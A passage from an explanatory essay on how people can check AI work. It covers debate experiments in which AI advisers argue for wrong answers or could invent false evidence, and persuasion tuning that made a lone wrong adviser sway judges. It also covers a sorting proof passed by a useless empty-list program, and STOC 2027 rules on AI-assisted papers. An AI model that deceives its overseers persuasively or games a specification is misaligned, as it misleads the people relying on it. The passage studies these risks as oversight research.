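The judges in Khan and colleagues' study gained the most, and they had the best evidence. They could trust a marked quotation without knowing the story. Khan and colleagues admit that without such a tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge could not find out. They also trained their judges and kept 21 of the original 30. Carro and colleagues list earlier experiments that were less successful. Short debates over reading questions did not help people, and debate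 has not consistently beaten simply answering the question when the debaters know nothing that the judge does not.

A persuasive wrong answer did the most damage when nobody argued against it. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. With AI models as judges, this made debates more accurate, because better arguments helped the side with the right answer more. But it made a single adviser more dangerous, because the adviser's persuasiveness improved most when it argued for the wrong answer. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer in 140 sessions where the judge had started with the right one. The judge gave up the right answer in about half of these sessions. Among judges with mainstream views, 60% did.

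The single adviser in this comparison was wrong half the time, more often than a good chatbot would be, so the comparison probably understates how useful single advisers are in everyday use. Rahman and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate for a better one. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. An adviser that was right 70% of the time would therefore bring them to about 70%, the same as debate. One that was right 95% of the time would bring them to about 82%, though they would do better by simply accepting its answers. Debate is therefore most useful where AI is often wrong or has been set up to mislead. The estimate assumes that people would treat a reliable adviser as they treated this one, which may not be true.

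Carro and colleagues also raised accuracy from 46% to 65% by pooling the votes of small groups and giving more weight to confident judges. Letting people discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further.

Only one of these results concerns what judges learned. After a debate, Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a different point within the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, might get a question about an accident in 2000. These judges were right 58% of the time, with a margin of error from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. All the trials also used questions with a right answer. If two AIs argued about whether a mix needs more bass, the listener would still have to decide by ear.

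### Programs that check the work

A proof checker can test a mathematical proof much as tests check code. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean, a widely used checker, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts Lean then has to understand only the statement being proved, however long the proof is. As with a chess engine, she can rely on the verdict even if she couldn't reach it herself.

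A learner who relies on a proof still has to understand the statement it proves. Suppose a beginner asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the result is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof would be correct even though the program was useless. She would have to know that the proof should also show that the result contains every item she started with in order to notice the problem.

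A person can now have a correct result without understanding why it is correct. The committee for the 2027 STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Such authors probably could not explain their result or say what to work on next. The committee worries about talks whose speakers cannot answer basic questions.

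For 2027, STOC limited each author to five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper, in which at least one author explains the main ideas of the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. They may also use AI to help check that the proofs are correct.

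The rules therefore check separately whether a result is correct and whether its author understands it. An AI can help with the first, but the second calls for something like the tests without AI that researchers gave programmers and schoolchildren. A video is a weak version of such a test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote for her, and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step is necessary. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but reviewers could hardly ask them about every paper. The STOC submission list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years.

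That growth does not show how many authors fail to understand their papers, since AI also helps people who understand their work to write more. The committee describes the rules as experiments. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, it will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the videos helped reviewers distinguish authors who understand their papers from those who don't.
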